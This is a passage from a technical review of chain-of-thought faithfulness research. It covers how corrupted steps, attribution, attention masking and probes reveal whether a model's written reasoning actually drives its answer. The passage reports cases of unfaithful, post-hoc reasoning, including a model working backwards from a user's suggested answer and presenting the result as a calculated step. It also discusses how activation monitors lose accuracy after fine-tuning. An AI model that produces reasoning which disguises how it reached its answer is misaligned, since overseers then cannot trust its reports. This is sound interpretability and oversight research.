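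The follow-up shows that the model can usually reach the right answer quickly from some activation, but not that it has that activation, or anything equivalent, at the end of the prompt. Both studies also move information from the reasoning to a point before it. To test whether an early answer causes the final one, a researcher would copy activations from before the reasoning in one run into the same place in another run, where the model was going to give a different answer. The arithmetic experiment by Kudo and colleagues came closer to this, and the copied activations in that experiment affected the answer only through the written steps.

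### Corrupting a step at different levels of difficulty

Researchers can also alter the chain of thought instead of the activations, to see how strongly the text constrains the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* takes reasoning that led Gemma 2 9B to a correct answer, corrupts one step, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. The corrupted step might contain a wrong number or a confident claim that a wrong option is correct. The model can then bypass the error without comment, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer.

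The table gives the share of continuations that followed the error, for Gemma and two other models.

| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma followed errors more often on questions that are harder for it. Its accuracy falls from 86.5% on GSM8K to 74.8% on MMLU and 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. The kind of error can't explain this, because Gemma followed wrong numbers in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but in 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. The distilled reasoning model followed errors less often overall, and its rates didn't rise steadily with difficulty.

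The size of the effect is less certain. In a random sample of continuations, human annotators found that Gemma followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, whereas the automatic labels gave 44%. The annotators' rates were 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the benchmarks rank in the same order but the differences between them are smaller. The distinction between bypassing and correcting an error is even less reliable. Among the continuations that didn't follow the error, the share labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the labelling model.

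Difficulty isn't the only factor either. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B followed misleading reasoning to the wrong answer on 70% of questions in Anachronisms, a task that is easy for it. Small edits there made the finished argument imply the opposite answer, whereas a model given one bad step on GSM8K still has the rest of the solution to write. This also means that a bypass doesn't prove there was an early answer, because Gemma may redo the calculation from the question.

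*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also tested whether activations control the model's reaction to an error. Probes could predict fairly well whether Gemma would bypass, correct or follow the error. But steering along a probe direction changed none of 726 bypasses, and random directions did no better or worse. Steering with eight directions at once, at the highest strength, changed 14 of 57 cases in which the model had followed the error. A direction that predicts the model's reaction can therefore have almost no effect on it when used for steering.

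A further problem with tests that corrupt the text is that the model may treat altered text differently from its own. *Schrödinger’s CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers had the model add three-digit numbers in writing and changed a digit in one of the steps. On average, the next number was consistent with the altered digit only 39.3% of the time. When the model could continue freely, it openly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 responses that the researchers read.

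They then made the same change inside the model by patching activations one layer at a time. For one of the addition steps, the model mostly followed the altered digit if they patched a layer between the 5th and the 19th, and mostly kept its original result if they patched an earlier or later one. Kang and colleagues infer that the early layers detect the inconsistency and the model then stops relying on the faulty number, but that an edit in the middle layers comes too late for the early layers to detect.

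If this is right, a model can depend on a written step in normal use and still ignore that step when someone corrupts it. Conversely, faithfulness training that uses corrupted reasoning could teach a model to accept errors it would otherwise have caught, without making it rely any more on the reasoning it writes itself.

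## Attributing the answer to the prompt or to the reasoning

Steering, patching and corrupted text show how a model responds to interference. *Attribution* methods estimate how much each token or internal component contributed to the model's answer in an ordinary run.

Attribution can give a different result from a probe. Even if a probe at the colon detects the yes about Mbappé, that doesn't show whether the model later takes its final answer from the question or from the sentences it has written since. A model with no early answer may still ignore its reasoning and compute the answer from the question just before giving it.

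### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, divide a response into the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. As in *CASE*, the ideal is that the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning (P → C → A), with no direct path. They break this ideal down into three properties:

- Reasoning is *sufficient* if it settles the answer, which means that the entropy H(A | C) is low.
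- It is *complete* if the prompt adds almost nothing once the reasoning is known, so that the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- It is *necessary* if changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Entropy measures uncertainty. With four options, it is 2 bits when all are equally likely and about 0.24 bits when one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. Jia and colleagues calculate it with a separate reference model that is given only the reasoning, so it measures how much an outside reader could learn from the text.

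Reasoning can have one property without the others. A post-hoc argument that ends with "so the answer is B" is sufficient, but it isn't necessary if the model would have answered B from the prompt anyway. Reasoning can also be necessary but incomplete, for instance if the answer depends on both the written reasoning and a hint that the reasoning doesn't mention.

### Gradient shares

To estimate completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues use gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an input changed very slightly. Let e_t be the vector that represents token t when it enters the model. Let L_A be the loss on the answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The sensitivity of the answer to token t is

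g_t = ‖∂L_A / ∂e_t‖

and the two shares are

prompt share = (sum of g_t over P) / (sum of g_t over P, C and A)

reasoning share = (sum of g_t over C) / (sum of g_t over P, C and A)

A high prompt share suggests that the model is bypassing its reasoning, and a high reasoning share suggests that it relies on it.

Suppose the prompt is "Three pens cost £2. Twelve cost?", and the model writes "Four sets, so 4 × 2 = 8", then answers "£8". The values below are invented, and each word or symbol counts as one token.

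| Part | Value of g for each token | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Three 0.3, pens 0.1, cost 0.1, £ 0.1, 2 0.3, Twelve 0.4, cost 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | Four 0.2, sets 0.1, so 0.1, 4 0.5, × 0.2, 2 0.5, = 0.2, 8 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Answer | £ 0.6, 8 0.0 | 0.6 |

The total is 5.0, so the prompt share is 1.4 / 5.0 = 0.28 and the reasoning share is 3.0 / 5.0 = 0.60. The other 0.12 comes from the pound sign in the answer, which affects the token after it.

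The shares depend on length. If the prompt also contained 20 words about the shop, each with a g of 0.1, the total would be 7.0. The prompt share would rise to 0.49 and the reasoning share would fall to 0.43, even though the answer would be as sensitive to the reasoning as before.

This matters most for agents, which act step by step in an environment and have long prompts full of instructions and past events. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that prompt tokens received 73–85% of the gradient when Qwen3 models chose an action. They didn't correct for length because they think it is part of why agents rely on their prompts. They also report that more than half of the tokens with the highest attention came from the prompt, but when a prompt is long, most tokens in a random sample would come from it too.

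Their behavioural test is better evidence. When they replaced the reasoning with text that supported a different action, models trained for longer were more likely to keep the action they would have chosen from the prompt alone.

Attention weights are an even less reliable guide to what a model uses. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares attention to the real reasoning with attention to a shuffled version. The difference was at most 6 percentage points for Qwen3-0.6B, which suggests that the model attends to that region of the text whatever it contains. The difference was 7 to 15 points for Qwen3-8B, so the larger model processes the content. But the paper finds that this can happen even when the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning.

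The prompt share also doesn't isolate the prompt's direct effect on the answer. The gradient for "Twelve" includes its indirect effect through the activations at the reasoning tokens, which attend to the prompt. But the words of the reasoning stay fixed during the calculation, so neither share measures how the prompt led the model to write "Four sets". If an early answer shaped the whole argument and the model then copied its final answer from the last line, the reasoning share would be high.

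One way to include this influence is to trace it back through the generated text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links each generated token to both the prompt and earlier generated tokens. The researchers tested the method by removing prompt sentences in order of estimated importance and measuring how quickly the probability of the output fell. In one set of tests, it beat ordinary attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

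### Masking attention

The other measures that Jia and colleagues propose come from blocking attention. If the answer tokens can't attend to the prompt, the model produces the distribution p(A | C). If they can't attend to the reasoning, it produces p(A | P). The researchers compare each with the normal distribution, p(A | P, C), using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

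KL-DE = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C))

KL-Nec = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P))

A low KL-DE ("direct effect") means the answer hardly changes when the model answers without direct access to the prompt, which suggests the reasoning is complete. A high KL-Nec means the answer changes a lot when the model answers without access to the reasoning, which suggests the reasoning is necessary.

The first mask hides the prompt, but information from the prompt can still reach the answer through the reasoning tokens. Those tokens attended to the prompt when the model processed them, so their activations may contain information that isn't in their text. If the model has copied an early answer into those activations, it can still use that answer under the mask, and KL-DE will be low.

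KL divergences are also hard to interpret when a model is nearly certain of its answer. Here are four invented cases with two options, B and C, using natural logarithms:

| Normal run (B, C) | Masked run (B, C) | Does the answer change? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 40%, 60% | yes | 0.08 |
| 99.9%, 0.1% | 90%, 10% | no | 0.10 |
| 99.9%, 0.1% | 0.1%, 99.9% | yes | 6.89 |
| 99.999%, 0.001% | 0.001%, 99.999% | yes | 11.51 |

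The second case has a higher divergence than the first, although the answer stays the same. The last two cases have the same practical result, but their divergences differ widely. An average over many questions can therefore reflect how confident the model is as much as how often the mask changes its answer.

Jia and colleagues saw such an effect in a model they had trained to repair code. KL-DE depended strongly on the model's certainty, but didn't simply rise or fall with it. The prompt share of the gradient varied much more smoothly, probably because greater certainty shrinks the gradients for all tokens by a similar factor, which cancels out in a share.

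One advantage of the masking measures is that researchers can estimate them with an open model when the original model's weights aren't available. But a necessity score from a substitute model shows only whether the substitute needed the reasoning. A strong substitute might solve the problem from the prompt alone even if the original model couldn't.

### The validation on hinted questions

To check their measures, Jia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B science questions from GPQA, with and without a hint. They kept only the questions where the hint changed the model's answer. Four language models then judged whether the reasoning explicitly acknowledged the hint's influence. By this standard, 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's responses were faithful, compared with 54.3% for the DeepSeek model.

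The entropy and gradient measures ranked the two models in the same order. Qwen3-8B's reasoning left less uncertainty about the answer, and its answers had a lower prompt share and a higher reasoning share. The difference in KL-Nec was also statistically significant, but in the wrong direction, because hiding the reasoning changed Qwen3-8B's answers less than the other model's.

The researchers infer that KL-Nec has some bias but don't identify it. KL-Nec uses the same formula as KL-DE, so near-certain answers could distort it, but the researchers showed that problem only for KL-DE and on a different task. Another possible cause is the choice of questions, since a hint in the prompt had already changed the model's answer to each one. A model that couldn't see its reasoning could follow the hint again, and the divergence would then be small even if the reasoning had mattered in the normal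 run.

The successful measures passed a fairly easy test. With only two models to rank, a meaningless measure has an even chance of getting the order right. The models also differ in size, training and probably in how much they write, which affects the gradient shares. And the results of Lewis-Lim and colleagues showed that acknowledging a hint isn't the same as relying on the reasoning. The validation therefore supports using the gradient shares to compare models, but it provides little evidence about whether they can identify an individual unfaithful response.

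When the reasoning mentions the hint, a more direct test is possible. Jia and colleagues change the value of the hint in either the prompt or the reasoning, measure how far the answer distribution shifts each time, and calculate

(shift from reasoning − shift from prompt) / (shift from reasoning + shift from prompt)

If changing the reasoning shifts the answer distribution by 0.6 and changing the prompt shifts it by 0.2, the index is (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. A positive value means that the answer depends more on the reasoning than on the prompt. The index is used to track models during faithfulness training.

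### Attribution graphs

Gradient shares and masks treat the model as a single unit. An *attribution graph* also shows intermediate steps inside it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them serve several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the model, made of 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For each prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add error terms wherever the replacement's activations differ from the original's. The graph then connects features by their influence on each other and on the next token. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

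A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is how active s is and w_{s→t} is the strength of its connection to t. The researchers remove the weak connections and group related features by hand.

When Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas and from there to Austin. Such a graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by changing the features in Claude itself. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

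They used the same method on a chain of thought. A user asked Claude for help finding cos(23423) and multiplying it by 5, and said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude can't calculate this cosine directly, but its reasoning gave a value beginning with 0.8. The graph showed that the 8 came from features for the suggested answer, 4, combining with features for dividing by 5 to produce 4 / 5 = 0.8. Claude had worked backwards from the user's answer and then presented the result as a step toward it.

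The text gives little sign that Claude worked backward from the user's suggested answer. The correct cosine is about 0.76, so a reader who checked it could take 0.8 for a rounded value. But suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Claude's response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude consistently produced reasoning that ended at the new one. When they made the same change to a problem involving the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, it got the right answer every time.

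Measures based only on the final answer could miss this kind of unfaithfulness. Once the text contains 0.8, Claude can multiply it by 5 to get 4. The reasoning would then be sufficient, and probably also complete and necessary, even though the user's suggestion had determined the 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues found the problem in the graph because they traced that intermediate value instead of the final answer.

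Measuring faithfulness step by step can still miss the prompt's influence. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) map which earlier steps each step logically needs, then measure how much it depends on any others and treat that extra dependence as unfaithful. But their formulas always take the question as given, so they wouldn't count a step's hidden dependence on a hint in the question.

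Another case from Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to testing for an early answer. Asked to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the probability of the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break. Cox and colleagues did not run this kind of test at the colon in their steering experiments. However, a planned rhyme is not an answer to a question, and the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

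### How far the case studies generalize

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as existence proofs and a biased sample. The cases therefore show that Claude can reason backwards from a hint, but not how often it does. The cosine example is also somewhat artificial, and the researchers had a clear idea beforehand of what they would find. Because the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them, it can't show why Claude attended to the user's suggestion.

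Larger studies suggest the patterns vary by task. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) built a graph for each reasoning step of Llama 3.1 8B and trained a classifier to recognise incorrect steps from the graph's structure. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.92 on synthetic arithmetic, compared with 0.76 for the best other method, but only 0.70 on GSM8K's school maths problems. The structures that indicated an error were highly specific to each type of task. The study concerned correctness, and signs of unfaithful reasoning might generalise better, but it provides no evidence that a pattern found in one cosine problem would identify post-hoc reasoning on other tasks.

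Full graphs of long reasoning also require too much computation, according to Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. They instead select a few tokens per sentence, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed, and build small graphs from them. Their score measures how much the sequence of graphs differs from a representation of the written sentences.

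The method outperformed earlier detectors on four datasets. However, it represents the sentences as an average of the model's activations, so its score compares two internal readings rather than comparing the computation with the meaning of the text. The datasets' labels also rely on observable signs of unfaithfulness, so they may miss reasoning that looks sound but came after the answer.

Attribution sometimes points to neither the question nor the reasoning. In a maths problem that *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes, a model's preference for a wrong token came overwhelmingly from the marker that opens every input, which contains no information about the problem. Very little came from the reasoning. The paper attributes the error to a built-in bias of the model, but a calculation that counted the marker as part of the prompt would wrongly suggest that the model had used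 the question.

### Features shared with the direct answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compare a run in which the model answers directly with one in which it reasons first. In each run, they take the residual stream at the position where the answer comes next. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to break such vectors down into features, gives a list of active features for each run. If S_direct and S_reasoned are the two sets, one measure of their overlap is

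Jaccard similarity = (number of features in both sets) / (number of features in either set)

If the direct run activates "footballer", "tackle" and "plausible", and the reasoned run activates "tackle", "plausible" and "conclusion", the similarity is 2 / 4 = 0.5.

Overlap alone doesn't show that the model uses the shared features, so the researchers subtract them from the residual stream r of the direct run:

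r′ = r − (the contribution of the shared features)

Δp = P(answer | r) − P(answer | r′)

If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 without the shared features, Δp is 0.6. Wang and colleagues regard a high Δp as evidence of faithful reasoning and a value near zero as a possible sign of post-hoc reasoning. They tested five models on four benchmarks. The table gives averages over all layers for two of the models. The overlap is the share of the direct run's features that also appear in the reasoned run.

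| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B: overlap | Qwen3-8B: Δp | Llama 3.1 8B: overlap | Llama 3.1 8B: Δp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51% | 0.92 | 71% | 0.37 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 50% | 0.80 | 68% | 0.28 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 61% | 0.64 | 75% | 0.15 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 33% | 0.17 | 50% | 0.04 |

Llama has more overlap than Qwen on every benchmark but a much lower Δp, so overlap is a poor guide to influence. Removing an equal number of unshared features had almost no effect, so Δp probably doesn't just reflect damage to the model. But some of the shared features were generic, appearing on over 90% of questions. Without them, Llama kept only 30% of its effect on LogiQA, while Qwen3-8B kept all of it.

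The same result could equally indicate post-hoc reasoning. The direct run contains no reasoning, so if the same features produce the answer in both runs, the model may have computed it from the question each time. The chain of thought may then have contributed nothing, which Jia and colleagues would call a bypass.

Part of the disagreement arises because Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as the reuse of influential features between the two runs, not as dependence on the text. Post-hoc reasoning can be accurate, since a model might reach "impossible" immediately and then accurately report why. But the overlap doesn't show that the report is accurate either, because the features come from the answer position, not the reasoning. In their case studies, some influential shared features had no counterpart in the text.

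The differences between benchmarks fit the post-hoc interpretation fairly well. Δp is highest on ARC-Easy, where Lanham and colleagues found that removing the reasoning hardly ever changed a model's answer, and lower on LogiQA, where their model depended more on its reasoning. However, they tested a different model. Δp also can't exceed the probability that the model gives its direct answer at the start, so low values on GSM8K may partly mean that the models were unsure of their direct answers.

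Wang and colleagues also removed the shared features from the reasoned run and found similarly large effects. They conclude that these features aren't shallow heuristics that stop mattering once the model can reason. But a heuristic that determines the answer in both runs would produce the same result. The study also includes only questions where the direct and final answers agree, which excludes the cases where the reasoning most clearly changed the outcome.

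Masking could help separate the two interpretations. If the shared features stay active at the answer position when a mask hides the reasoning, the model could be getting them from the question. If they disappear, it is probably getting them from the reasoning.

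## How to compare a model before and after faithfulness training

Probes, interventions and attribution methods each measure one model at a time, so finding out what faithfulness training changes requires comparing three models: the original, a copy trained for faithfulness, and a *matched control*, a second copy fine-tuned on comparable data without the faithfulness objective. All three should answer the same questions in the same prompt format, and the early-answer probe should read activations at the same token position in each.

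The control is necessary because any fine-tuning changes a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of random text. The average difference in activations revealed the subject of the training, although the text was unrelated to it. When the researchers steered one model with this difference and asked for a joke, it wrote about a method for baking cakes, the subject of its training data. Faithfulness training often uses narrow data too, such as arithmetic problems with hints, so a simple before-and-after comparison could detect the subject of the data instead of the effect of the training objective.

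Suppose a probe at the colon has an AUC of 0.95 on the original model, 0.88 on the control and 0.86 on the faithfulness-trained model (invented figures). The AUC fell by 0.09 with faithfulness training, but it also fell by 0.07 in the control, so at most 0.02 of the drop comes from the faithfulness objective. Even that could be chance. Mendi and Bent repeated the same training with three random seeds and found that results varied more between these runs than between training objectives. They therefore treat the training run, not the question, as the unit of comparison, so a study needs several runs of each kind.

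Jia and colleagues come close to an ideal control for reinforcement learning. Their standard and modified runs generate responses and assign rewards in the same way, and differ only in how they update the model.

### Carrying a probe over and fitting a new one

A *carried-over* probe keeps the vector w from the original model, while a *refitted* probe uses a w recalculated from the trained model's activations. Both probes need labels from the trained model's answers. If the labels came from the original model's answers, an early answer that training had changed would look like a missing one.

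- If both probes work, the information is still there in much the same form.
- If only the refitted probe works, training has moved the information to a different direction. The carried-over probe alone would have suggested that the early answer was gone.
- If neither works, a linear probe can no longer read the answer at that token. The model may have stopped computing it, or may store it at another token or in a more complicated form.
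- If only the carried-over probe works, the refitted one probably had too few training examples.

The second outcome is common. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models for four safety-related properties, such as whether a prompt contains personal data, and then fine-tuned the models. Depending on the fine-tuning method, 43% to 54% of the carried-over probes lost at least 0.05 AUC. In the cases that Duan checked, refitting recovered a median of 98% of the loss. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, and probes for requests that a model should refuse were the least fragile. Even a little fine-tuning can cause such a loss. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 256 examples lowered the probes' scores by 8.1 points.

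Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that carried-over probes lost almost no performance after much heavier training. Distillation and instruction tuning rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe's score doesn't change when activations shift at right angles to its vector, so a large rotation can have little effect on it.

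The studies' results may differ because their probes read different tokens. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the request, whereas Duan read only the final token of the prompt. In *Represented but misread* (2026), Laubrock used probes to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Probes that read the text itself carried over with little loss. At the last token of the prompt, the loss in the upper third of the layers averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in d′, the distance between the two groups' scores in standard deviations. Refitted probes still worked there, though in four of the six model families they did worse after post-training on at least one set of texts. An early-answer probe has to read the colon, which is also a final token, so carried-over probes may be least reliable there.

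Information can also disappear during training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes two ways that probes failed as training continued. In one, the activations drifted, and probes carried over from an earlier checkpoint fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 training steps. In the other, newly fitted probes lost accuracy too, so the information was gone.

Duan's repair method gives a third reading. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models, learns a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the mapped activations. The method repaired all 111 cases that needed it. If such a map restored an early-answer probe, the answer's representation would have shifted along with the rest of the activations, so the change would not be specific to the answer.

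Reinforcement learning may cause much less drift. The checkpoints that Tsatsos examined had activations almost identical to the base model's (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998). If faithfulness training changes a model that little, unchanged probe results are weak evidence about what stronger training would do.

Raw scores from two probes aren't on the same scale, so a study that compares scores rather than AUCs has to calibrate them. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) rescaled each probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true statements averaged 1. They also trained models on narrow harmful data that made them misbehave more broadly. This training rotated the truth direction in Llama 3.3 70B by about 55°. Probes fitted to the original model and probes refitted after training both showed that the model now represented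 some harmful falsehoods as closer to true.

Even if probes work perfectly on the model before and after training, training may have changed how the model uses the information. Laubrock tested this with negated statements about geography. In the base version of Apertus 8B, a probe separated true from false statements perfectly, but the model's own answers tended to rank them the wrong way round. After supervised fine-tuning, a refitted probe and the model's answers both separated them perfectly. Copying the fine-tuned model's layer-16 activations at the tokens after the statement into the base model corrected the base model's answers. Similar patching between an original and a faithfulness-trained model could show where training had its effect, although Laubrock found that patched models sometimes behave unlike either of the models they combine.

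### Separate probes for the direct and final answers

The model's direct answer may differ from its final answer, so a probe for the final answer can become less accurate just because the chain of thought changes the answer more often.

Take 100 yes/no questions, with 50 final answers of each kind, and a probe that reads the direct answer perfectly and nothing else. It gives a score of 1 to every direct yes and 0 to every direct no. If the direct and final answers agree on 90% of the questions, 45 of the 50 final yeses score 1 and the other five score 0. For the final noes, these numbers are reversed. There are 2,500 pairs of a final yes and a final no, and ties count as half:

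| Pairs | 90% agreement | 70% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right order | 45 × 45 = 2,025 | 35 × 35 = 1,225 |
| Tied | 450 | 1,050 |
| Wrong order | 5 × 5 = 25 | 15 × 15 = 225 |
| AUC for the final answer | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| AUC for the direct answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the early and final answers agree at rate a and the disagreements are split evenly, the AUC for the final answer is a² + a(1 − a) = a. Training that lowers agreement from 90% to 70% would lower the AUC from 0.90 to 0.70, even though the early answer is as readable as before. Differences of this size are realistic. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured rates that amount to 75% agreement for instruction-tuned models and 35% for distilled ones, though on multiple-choice questions.

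To train a direct-answer probe, the researcher records the activations at the colon in the normal run and takes the labels from a separate run without reasoning. The direct answers need to vary, because labels that are nearly all the same can't train a useful probe. For example, when Mendi and Bent turned off reasoning in Qwen3-8B, the model chose to speak up at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning.

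The most informative questions are those where the model's direct answer differs from its final answer after the chain of thought. When the two agree, any probe that predicts one also predicts the other. When they differ, a probe that detects only the direct answer has an AUC of 0 for the final answer, while a probe that detects the answer the reasoning will reach has an AUC of 1.

When a model's answers with and without reasoning differ on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is correct. If reasoning usually fixes mistakes, a probe that tracks the correct answer will seem to predict the final one. Testing the probe on cases where reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one can rule this out.

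There may not be many such questions. If the answers agree on 90% of 500 test questions, only 50 remain, and the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is then about 0.08. On some of those 50, the answers may differ only because the model samples its words at random, so each question needs several runs. The three models will also change their answers on different questions, so it helps to look separately at any questions on which all three change their answers.

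### Accuracy, answer balance and length

Training can also change agreement between the two answers by making the model more accurate. If a model gets 95% of yes/no questions right both with and without reasoning, its two answers must agree on at least 90% of them, whatever role the reasoning plays. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) examined a measure that treats such agreement as a sign of unfaithfulness, and found that it correlated strongly with accuracy after correcting for models' sensitivity to the order of the options. A probe can be misleading for a similar reason. If it detects a feature of the question that correlates with the correct answer, its AUC for predicting the model's final answer will rise as the model becomes more accurate.

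It helps to compare the models at similar accuracy and to test them at several points during training. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) studied models that reason in their activations instead of in text. It found that accuracy can rise during training while the answers become less sensitive to changes in the required reasoning path.

If training shifts a model toward one answer, its answers with and without reasoning can agree more often by chance. A model that says yes 90% of the time in both conditions will agree with itself on 82% of questions even if the two answers are unrelated. A shift toward yes can also make a probe carried over from before training less accurate at a fixed cutoff without changing its AUC, though the AUC estimate becomes less precise if few no answers remain.

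Longer reasoning affects the other methods more than the probe at the colon, because it increases the reasoning's share of the gradient and gives researchers more tokens at which to steer. Length also isn't evidence of faithfulness. In Young's tests, OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest reasoning (a median of 3,818 tokens) but ranked tenth of 12 models for acknowledging hints, while GPT-OSS-120B ranked second with a median of 951.

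### Expected results for each effect of training

Faithfulness training could change only the text of the chain of thought, reduce the influence of the early answer, or stop the model from computing an early answer. The table shows how a faithfulness-trained model should compare with its matched control in each case. These are predictions based on how the methods work, not experimental results.

| Measurement | Only the text changes | The early answer has less influence | No early answer |
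|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe, direct answer | As good as in the control | As good as in the control | Close to a text-only classifier |
| Refitted probe, final answer | As good as in the control | Worse if the two answers agree less often | Close to a text-only classifier |
| Carried-over probes | Like the refitted probes, or worse because of drift | Like the refitted probes, or worse because of drift | Close to a text-only classifier |
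| Steering up to the colon | Flips as many answers | Flips fewer answers | Unclear |
| Attribution | Similar shares for prompt and reasoning | Less to the prompt, more to the reasoning | Usually less to the prompt, more to the reasoning |

Steering should use a direction refitted to each model, since a carried-over direction might flip fewer answers only because the model's own direction shifted during training. It should also stop at the colon, unlike Cox and colleagues' steering. The steering result is unclear in the last column because a model that no longer computes an early answer may still respond to one that a researcher adds. Attribution isn't decisive there either, because the model could still wait until the end and compute its answer from the question.

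The middle column applies if the early answer loses influence overall. If training weakens only its direct effect, steering up to the colon would flip about as many answers as in the control, while attribution would shift toward the reasoning. To isolate the direct effect, a researcher could steer up to the colon but make the model continue from the reasoning it wrote without steering. Different wording in the reasoning then couldn't explain any answers that still flip.

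## What changes inside when training ties the answer to the reasoning

No published study seems to have run an early-answer probe on both a model trained to depend on its reasoning and a matched control. Researchers have instead edited such models' reasoning, measured how sensitive their answers are to each part of it, and probed for something other than an early answer. These studies provide fairly good evidence that training can make the final answer depend more on the written reasoning, but much less evidence about whether the model still has an answer before the reasoning begins.

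### Training on disrupted reasoning

Debjit Paul and colleagues published an early method, FRODO, in 2024. According to Swaroop and colleagues, it trained small models to write correct steps and to reason reliably from them, using counterfactual examples from a language model and pairs of preferred and rejected responses. People had to filter the generated reasoning by hand, which Swaroop and colleagues designed LIFT to avoid.

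LIFT starts with a question q, the model's reasoning r and its answer a. To test a step, it searches a collection of about 350,000 facts and equations for the group closest in topic to the step, and takes the fact in that group that resembles the step least. The model rewrites this fact in the style of the original step, puts it in the step's place and continues the reasoning from there. If r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the reasoning with step i replaced and everything after it rewritten, the score of the step is

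s_i = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

If the original answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, for instance, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. The researchers keep the examples that score between 0.5 and 8. In lower-scoring examples, the model usually ignored the misplaced fact or corrected itself, and higher-scoring ones were usually incoherent. They then fine-tune the model on the reasoning that follows the replaced step, giving more weight to examples with higher scores. They give the replaced step no weight, so the model learns to continue from an irrelevant fact without learning to write one.

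To protect accuracy, the researchers append the correct answer to the higher-scoring examples. This could work against the main aim, because when the disrupted reasoning leads to a wrong conclusion, the model learns to give the right answer anyway, most obviously by getting it from the question. Their ablation fits this explanation. Without any training on answers, Qwen3-8B had an average score of 3.14 on GSM8K's school maths problems but solved only 39% of them. With the default weight on answers, it scored 1.33 and solved 87%. However, a model that has become worse at maths may also be easier to disrupt.

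The table shows results on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require combining several facts. Arrows go from the baseline to the LIFT model. "Truncation" is the fall in the answer's log-probability when the researchers remove a step and everything after it.

| Model | Baseline accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score for replaced steps | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
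| Mistral-7B | 72% | 77% → 84% | 0.07 → 0.72 | 0.21 → 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 87% → 91% | 0.09 → 0.45 | 0.15 → 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57% | 87% → 86% | 0.03 → 0.58 | 0.15 → 0.48 |

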